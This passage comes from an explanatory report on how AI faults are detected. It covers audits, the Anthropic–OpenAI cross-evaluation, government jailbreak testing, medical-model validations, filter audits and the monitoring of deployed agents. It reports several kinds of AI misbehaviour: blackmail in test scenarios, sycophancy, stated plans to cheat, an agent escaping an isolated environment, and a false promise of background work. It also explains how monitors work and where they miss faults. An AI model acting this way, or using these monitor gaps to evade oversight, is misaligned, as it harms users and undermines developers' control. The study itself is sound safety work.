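A method that works on one kind of fault may also fail on another. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

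Planted faults are therefore useful for comparing tools or levels of access, but they don't show what share of natural faults a team would find. To find the wrong dose on the hospital ward, for example, someone had to ask about that drug and know that the figure was wrong, even though the chatbot had not learned to hide the error.

Some evidence suggests that the methods also work on faults that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's auditing agents, which found seven of ten planted behaviours, also found unplanned ones in the company's Claude 4 models, such as a tendency to drift into spiritual language in very long conversations.

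### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public programming interface, with some safety filters relaxed.

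Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than it had expected when their standing instructions encouraged them to. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, including Anthropic's own. Some encouraged simulated users who seemed to have lost touch with reality, usually after first suggesting that they get help.

OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. These refusals often prevented false statements but made the models less useful, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training, but they did better than any of OpenAI's models when a user's request conflicted with the system's standing instructions.

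OpenAI replied that Anthropic's results mostly matched its existing priorities and that it had already seen the strength of its reasoning models in its own tests. But OpenAI had published no evaluations of sycophancy when Anthropic tested for it. The first came with GPT-5, after Anthropic had finished testing. OpenAI also welcomed tests in areas it had not prioritised, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic credited OpenAI with new evidence about Claude's limitations but did not list which findings Anthropic itself had missed.

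Both companies also ran the tests on their own models, so two teams examined the same six models, each as an insider for some and an outsider for the others. This is close to the experiment needed to compare inside and outside testers, but the teams used different tests and knew their own models better, so the number of faults each side found can't be fairly compared.

The tests also reflected each company's existing concerns. Anthropic had designed some fictional scenarios around Claude's known problems, and o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs of a modified version of these scenarios. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models. This may partly explain why Claude did well on them.

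Anthropic connected OpenAI's models to tools through a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to their own setup. Even highly skilled outsiders can therefore mistake a fault in their equipment for one in the model. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much work to organize. Publishing the tests for others to run would be easier on a large scale.

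### Government tests of safeguards

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test developers' safeguards under voluntary agreements. Both are independent of the companies but often have far more access than a customer. AISI tested non-public versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving testers the scores that its filters assigned to their messages. Anthropic believes that the scores sped up the search for weaknesses and that working together for longer uncovered more complex ones. That is plausible, but no comparison group worked without the scores or for less time.

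These tests have found faults that developers missed. AISI reports finding dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent after release. Under some conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. It had studied an early version of the product before testing the released one, so time and inside knowledge contributed to its success, as well as independence.

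AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a rough measure of the expert effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. For some kinds of harmful request, that effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found some weakness in every system it tested.

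Results from 2026 vary widely:

| System | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026 | AISI | About 6 hours | Got prohibited hacking advice |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
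| Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | The testing firm 10a Labs | 20 hours | No success |

The OpenAI figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The other figures come from Anthropic's published description of the model, as reported in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

A few government experts succeeded in six hours, while a crowd largely failed in 1,000. Fable's safeguards may be better, or AISI's testers may be more skilled or have had more access. The hours also aren't directly comparable, because the public bounty averaged 100 attempts an hour, which suggests that much of it was automated or not very thoughtful. Anthropic says CAISI also tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the developer's account of the tester's opinion.

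Developers can also influence these tests by supplying the requests used in them. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, it used malicious requests supplied by OpenAI. It found a jailbreak that worked on all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If AISI had found no jailbreak, a sceptic could reasonably have asked whether the set left out requests that would have succeeded.

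A developer can also withhold access altogether. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI would not get access to Anthropic's latest model before launch, when safeguards are still easy to change. Testers without special access may not know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes professional testers who could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model was answering, and on one benchmark the weaker model took over every time.

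### Comparing developers and outsiders on equal terms

None of these experiments gave a developer's staff and an outside team the same system, access and time to look for faults that neither already knew about. Such a test would be feasible with a new model that neither team had worked on, but it would mostly measure skill, because it would remove the developer's usual advantage of knowing its own system.

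Independence may matter more after someone has found a fault. The players in an auditing game want to find one and face no pressure from an approaching launch. Researchers could measure the effect of that pressure by showing the same evidence to people with and without a stake in the launch, then comparing how serious each group considers the fault and whether they would delay the release.

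## Independent tests of systems already in use

Some hospitals that bought software to predict illness have checked its accuracy on their own patients. The developers often publish or share accuracy figures, so a hospital's result can be compared with the developer's for the same product.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment needs to start early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552, or about 7%, involved sepsis.

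The researchers' main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 0.63.

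At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to two choices Epic made in building the model. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill in different ways. It also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict the cases that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities, and did not count alerts as successes if they came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals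 or patients, though he also said its analysis wasn't wrong.

Epic's reply was mostly about the threshold. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers chose a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and left out the tuning a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on which threshold is chosen.

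Epic and the researchers cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, did not get antibiotics in time and scored high enough to trigger an alert. Epic described them as people doctors might otherwise have missed, while the researchers stressed that they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. The model raised alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients. That many alerts might be justified for such a deadly illness, provided that staff kept taking them seriously.

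Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, so the Michigan result was not an outlier. The gap between outside results and Epic's own figures was smaller for its model that predicts unplanned readmissions, for which the same review found an outside AUC of 0.70, against Epic's 0.73.

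### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems.

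The new version uses the current international definition of sepsis, which addresses one of the Michigan team's main complaints. Their study may not have prompted the change, however. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the study appeared.

The new model has a better AUC, but the right alert threshold varies between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's setting may miss far more cases than it expects. Even at these thresholds, 74% to 87% of the visits that triggered an alert did not involve sepsis. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason,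 so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it, so these results don't show how it performs without that adjustment. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### How much accuracy models lose at new hospitals

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive care patients will get worse. Only 84 of the studies tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied data for building it. On average, the AUC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in 18. Two public collections of US patient records featured in 83% of the 84 studies,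 so the review covers less variety than the number of studies suggests.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* summarises an earlier review of deep learning models that found larger losses. Almost a quarter of the reviewed studies reported a fall of more than 0.10.

Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, combined results from 44 studies of AI that looks for broken bones on CT scans. When researchers tested a system on scans from their own group or from the hospital that developed it, recall was 94%. On outside scans, recall was 85%, so the AI missed 15% of patients with fractures, up from 6%. The false positive rate hardly changed.

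Husarek and colleagues also found a recall of 77% for commercial products, compared with 88% for other systems. All of the tests of commercial products used outside scans, while many tests of the other systems used the easier internal ones, so the difference does not prove that the commercial products were worse.

### Facial analysis before and after an audit

It is hard to tell what the Michigan study changed, because Epic was already working on a new model. Two audits of facial analysis software allow a clearer before-and-after comparison.

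*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall while often failing on darker-skinned people. The study built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament and reported errors separately by gender and skin type. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women.

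IBM, Microsoft and Face++ updated their programs within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
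| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon's program had an overall error rate of only 8.7%, so a customer who saw just that figure could not have known how often it failed on darker-skinned women.

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates much like those of the named companies before their updates. This suggests that public criticism led to repairs, or at least sped them up. The evidence would be stronger if the first audit had included Amazon and Kairos, since they may have been improving too. The follow-up also used the same photographs as the first audit, so a company's score could have improved more on those than on other faces. *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) still describes the real-world effects of audits as difficult to understand.

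### Testing commercial filters from outside

The facial analysis audits measured one kind of error, wrong guesses, but an audit of a safety filter has to measure both the harmful text it lets through and the harmless text it blocks. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured both for five commercial services that detect hate speech, sold or offered free by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's sister company Jigsaw. Websites send such a service a comment and receive a score. They choose how high the score must be for them to block the comment or ask a person to check it.

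Hartmann and colleagues sent the services more than five million queries, using four collections of text that people or software had labelled as hateful or harmless. They ran the main tests in spring 2024 and again that summer, and the results were consistent. Jigsaw's service, Perspective, can be compared most clearly with its developer's own figures, because Jigsaw reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99.

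| Collection | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: long comments, published by Jigsaw | 0.97 | 79% | 3% |
| ToxiGen: mostly machine-written, with few openly hateful words | 0.83 | 25% | 1% |
| SBIC: stereotypes and implied insults | 0.74 | 45% | 22% |
| HateXplain: short, openly hateful posts | 0.70 | 79% | 42% |

Outsiders could reproduce Jigsaw's figure only on Jigsaw's own dataset. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged hardly any harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. On HateXplain, the AUC was poor, so changing the threshold would mostly have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

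Hartmann and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors by replacing a word for a majority group with one for a minority and leaving the rest of the sentence the same. Using the word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The services relied heavily on such words, so they tended to flag people who were describing their own group or arguing against hate, and to miss insults that named nobody. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless.

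Some of these apparent faults may be mistakes in the labels. When Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the hate speech that the services had supposedly missed, they judged 7% to 12% of it not to be hateful. The texts were all in English, and about half were hateful. On most websites far fewer comments are hateful, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what the filter flags.

Jigsaw advises against leaving decisions entirely to Perspective and explains how to interpret its scores. Google tells customers not to rely on its scores for accuracy. Such a warning is fair if a person reviews each flagged comment, but it is not much help to a small website with no reviewers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, most of the services give customers little guidance on choosing a threshold.

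Auditing the services from outside was slow, and three of the five charge for use. Perspective accepted only one query per second, and one part of the audit took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft's service.

### Why developers and outsiders get different figures

A developer and an outsider can report very different accuracy for the same product without either making a mistake. They may have used different data or thresholds, or tested the product for different purposes. One of them may also have published only the results it liked.

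Different data is the most likely explanation for the fracture results and for much of Perspective's drop in AUC. The equipment that produces the data can also affect results. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that breast cancer detection also differed between X-ray machines when radiologists worked without AI, so a low score at one clinic may be due as much to its machine as to the software. People who know a tool well may also get better results from it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of tests for fungal infections, notes that developers who prepare the samples and operate the instrument themselves avoid errors that ordinary clinicians will make.

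Lowering a system's detection threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* found that industry-funded studies reported a recall of 94%, compared with 89% in other studies, but also a higher false positive rate, at 14% compared with 10%. The higher recall could therefore reflect a lower threshold rather than bias in the products' favour. Chance could also explain the difference, because only four of the six funded studies reported how accurate the AI was on its own.

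The purpose of a test can matter even more, because a sepsis model may be good at confirming what doctors already suspect but poor at warning them earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a 2024 Michigan study in which the old model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% when they left out the later data. The model and the hospital were the same, so the gap came from the choice of which predictions to count, and it was larger than the gap between Epic's original figures and Michigan's. This may be partly because the old model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

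Selective reporting is harder to prove because the evidence is unpublished. Husarek and colleagues found a hint of it in the fracture studies. Recall was 85% in studies that took patients much as they came, 89% in those that openly excluded some, and 93% in those that did not explain how they had chosen their patients. Some researchers in the last group may have left out difficult scans, but that group had only seven studies, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

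Developers can be selective when their own products are tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye and found no published, peer-reviewed evidence for seven of them. Manufacturers had funded or helped to write 81 of the 131 studies of the other 29. That does not make the 81 studies wrong, but a manufacturer can decide which hospitals to work with and may have a say in whether a disappointing result is published.

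Epic says it is open with its customers, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying that customers can find accuracy figures for the model on a website. Other researchers may have to ask Epic for such figures. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the new model's AUC.

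The best way to find out which explanation is right is to change one thing at a time. Outside testers can apply the developer's threshold and definition of the illness to their own patients. If this reproduces the developer's figure, the two sides were measuring different things. If it doesn't, the patients probably differ or the developer's published figure overstated the system's performance.

### Which audits reach publication

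Outsiders can be selective too. An audit that finds a well-known product failing makes a better paper, and a much better headline, than one that finds it works about as well as its maker says. Researchers may also choose to test products they already suspect. A reader who sees only published audits could therefore think the products on sale are worse than they are. This is *publication bias*, which in developers' own studies usually makes products look better than they are.

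Together, the two biases can create a large gap between published results even when every test is honest. Suppose 100 hospitals test the same tool, and their AUCs form a bell curve around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 16 hospitals will get a result below 0.75. If only these 16 publish, the average published AUC will be about 0.72. If the developer advertises only the results above 0.85, the average it advertises will be about 0.88, roughly 0.15 higher.

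Nobody knows how strong this effect is in practice. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in the intensive care studies. But their review also counted tests that a model's own builders ran at a second hospital, and builders have more reason to hide bad results.

Some outside tests have produced favourable results. Wong and colleagues confirmed Epic's figure for its new model, and two of them, Wong and Singh, had also worked on the critical study of 2021. Soon after that study, an independent study by the MetroHealth hospital system and Case Western Reserve University reported benefits from sepsis warnings, and an Epic director discussed it in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Developers have good reason to publicise such findings. When a product passes an outside test without surprising anyone, it is not obvious who would publicise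 the result, unless the hospital announced the test in advance and has to report the result either way.

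## What developers find by monitoring live use

*Post-deployment monitoring* is the continuing collection and review of data on how a released system behaves and how people use it. A developer that receives live requests can do this for as long as people use the system, whereas a hospital that tests a prediction model learns how well it worked for one set of patients over one period. The developer also sees questions that no tester would have thought of.

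### From the log to a human reviewer

Monitoring starts with a log. For the hospital's chatbot, a useful entry would include the nurse's question, the page retrieved from the drug guide, the answer, the versions of the model and the filter, and anything the filter blocked. These records are often stored on different computers, and Rao and colleagues list scattered logs among the barriers to monitoring. If the page from the guide is missing from the log, a reviewer who finds a wrong dose in the answer can't tell where it came from.

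Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers read a sample. A random sample shows what ordinary use looks like but contains few rare faults. A targeted sample, such as conversations in which users complained, contains more faults but leaves out faults that nobody complains about.

In October 2026, OpenAI described a system that uses both kinds of sample and leaves most of the reading to other AI models. It monitors OpenAI's most capable models, mainly when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains the stages. Small classifiers called activation probes first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and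 use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag, because it doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

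Users can also report faults by clicking a thumbs-down button or complaining to the deployer. But one expert told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Human reviewers then check some of the flagged conversations. This can be slow, because a transcript may involve difficult code or several languages, and a proper check can take a lot of research.

### What NIST learned from people who monitor AI

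Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. They invited 33 experts from US federal agencies to one and 26 outside experts to another. The third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. (Their report gives a total of "over 250", but these figures add up to 216.) They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted workshop comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

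| Category | What it checks | Some of the difficulties | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable sets of correct answers; gradual decline is hard to detect | Are the doses right? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs scattered across many computers | Is the filter running? |
| Human factors | Whether the system is clear and useful to people | Little knowledge of what users want or how their behaviour changes | Do nurses still check the guide? |
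| Security | Whether it resists attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect | Can a stranger get patient data? |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Rules change and differ between places | Does it give doses that hospital policy forbids? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people more widely | Harm may be spread thinly over thousands of people | Do hospitals that use it make fewer errors overall? |

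Some barriers apply to every category. There are few trusted standards, companies share little information, and systems change quickly. Monitoring costs money and needs skilled staff, while companies face competitive pressure to release quickly. One attendee pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, although the difference could also reflect who came to the workshops. The report collects opinions, so it shows which problems worry practitioners but not how many faults go unnoticed because of each.

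### Looking for faults that nobody expected

A monitor that checks only for known faults will not find new ones. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, started from users' reactions instead. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed this, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. They then assessed whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and grouped similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

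One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete some data but didn't make clear whether it should clear certain cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote one that removed the rows, and the user ran it and came back to complain about the lost data. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly said it would work on a task in the background, then said hours later that it couldn't. The judges also found some faults that the users did not appear to notice.

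A doubled rate helps the search, but most breaches may still be in other conversations. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all breaches. The method is better for discovering a new kind of fault, which may take only a few examples, than for measuring how often it happens.

Sheahan also tested the judges against labels from human experts. GPT-5 was better than the older o3 model at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. The test set deliberately contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, so in live use a larger share of the judges' flags would be false alarms.

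Many users give no sign of a problem when an AI system fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, while 12% were clearly visible from the user's reaction. The rest were mixed.

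The 79% share of failures with no overt sign partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them the user sent only one message, so no later message could contain a complaint. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions, the models failed less often, but most of their failures still had no overt sign. This is to be expected, since each of those exchanges ended with the model's answer.

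Users may even like a harmful answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's view of reality or lead the user to judge or act in ways that were not true to their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. A search for worsening mood would probably miss a user who is pleased that Claude has agreed with a conspiracy theory.

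Ratings may also be a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports 194 conversations that users submitted with ratings and notes on the outcome. The 15 conversations in which the model misunderstood the request had an average rating of 2.80, while the seven with factual errors averaged 3.57. These samples are small, but the difference makes sense because people know when a chatbot has misunderstood them but often miss factual errors.

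### Monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. IT Brief UK reports that over five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work). No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the agents.

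The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. The rule of three suggests that the monitor's recall for such cases is above about 85% if there were 20 reports, and above 98% if there were 200.

Both figures apply only to the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice. Capture-recapture cannot correct for this, because the two lists are not independent. The employee and the monitor are both likely to catch an agent deleting the wrong file, and both may miss a subtle error in its code.

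A monitor that raises no alarms is also hard to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a working AI agent system that raised no alarms during 12 days of live use. The researchers did not count this as a success, because without any alarms they could not calculate what share were correct. OpenAI's deliberate tests at least show that its monitor could detect some moderate misbehaviour, though not that it would recognise scheming.

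A good record with one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. On a small set of replayed cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

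Monitoring can detect faults quickly when it is running. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But in July, OpenAI was not running these monitors in the tests where the Hugging Face break-in began.

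### Why most flags are false alarms

False alarms become an even bigger problem when faults are rarer than in the earlier filter example. Take 10 million conversations, of which one in 10,000 contains a fault, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not faulty | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,890 |

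The share of flags that are correct is called *precision*:

precision = 900 ÷ 100,890 ≈ 0.9%

Checking every flag would take one person about 8,400 hours at five minutes each. Counting every flag as a fault would overstate the number of faults a hundredfold.

Even if the monitor caught all 1,000 faults, its precision would be only 1%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%, and reducing it to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. Precision depends just as much on how common the fault is. In the study of Claude conversations, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so the original monitor's precision in detecting it would be at most about 8%.

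Reviewing in stages, as OpenAI does, makes the workload manageable. If a second reviewer with the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate checked the 100,890 flags, it would keep 810 of the 900 real faults and about 1,000 of the false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 45%, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

This assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, which is optimistic because the false alarms that reach the second reviewer are the harmless conversations that looked most like faults. If it wrongly kept 20% of them instead of 1%, about 20,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 4%.

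### What only the developer can see

Developers can compare test results with real use, which outsiders without the live data cannot do. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This surprised the company, because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested.

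Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated in their reasoning that they planned to cheat on a task, which let another model catch them by reading it. Companies may not want to show users this raw text, since it can contain material that breaks their rules. It is useful to a monitor only if the model writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from each model's reasoning and actions.

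A few outsiders are getting closer access to AI systems than a hospital that merely uses a chatbot has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will see behaviour that the monitors flagged and records of how OpenAI intervened. Another, METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

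### What the developer misses

Privacy rules and promises limit what a developer may read. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a user who gradually lost touch with reality over several weeks. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that promises to business customers may prevent companies from sharing logs. Those customers include the hospitals and banks where a fault could do the most damage.

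The harm may also happen after the conversation ends. OpenAI's judges learned that the Excel macro had deleted too much only because the user came back and said so. A nurse who doubts a dose is more likely to check the printed guide than to type a complaint. In the *MonitrLLM* study, 45 of the 194 conversations contained a failure, and most of these failures were clear only when researchers also read the user's note about what happened next.

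Monitoring reveals even less about psychological harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which tests monitors designed to detect risky patterns in chatbots' behaviour, cautions that these patterns alone cannot show whether a user was harmed. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time and assess their wellbeing separately.

A reviewing model may share the faults of the model it reviews. If both have learned the same wrong drug dose, the reviewer will approve the answer. Reviewers may also be biased towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models scored the correctness or risk of code and actions more leniently when these were presented as their own earlier work than when they had no label. Removing the label may reduce this bias, but it won't correct errors that both models share.

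Using two different models as reviewers doesn't rule out errors either, because both could be wrong about the same conversation. In the WildChat study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their labels for whether and how a conversation had failed, which shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't establish that they are correct.

Some faults are found only when a person reads what the system produces. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined eight weeks of failures in one working system of AI agents. Thousands of automated tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from happening again. People reading the output as ordinary users eventually discovered about 70% of the failures that had raised no usable alarm, for example by noticing that a daily summary "looked shallow". These results come from a single system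 with 22 recorded incidents, so the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

Finally, the developer has no complete list of faults to check its monitor against, but it can estimate how many the monitor missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the example above, the monitor missed 100 faults among 9.9 million unflagged conversations. A 5% sample would contain about 495,000 conversations and, on average, five of the missed faults. If reviewers found exactly five, the developer could be 95% confident that the monitor had missed between about 30 and 230, which would put its recall between 79% and 97%. This estimate is useful, but it depends on the reviewers recognising every fault in the sample. If they believed the wrong dose was right, they would find no faults and conclude that the monitor was nearly perfect.

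## Case reports: who noticed first, and how long it took

When a developer's tests and monitors miss a fault, a dated account of what happened can show who caught it and how late. Most of the dates needed to work out detection and notification delays come from the companies whose systems failed, and some are missing.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

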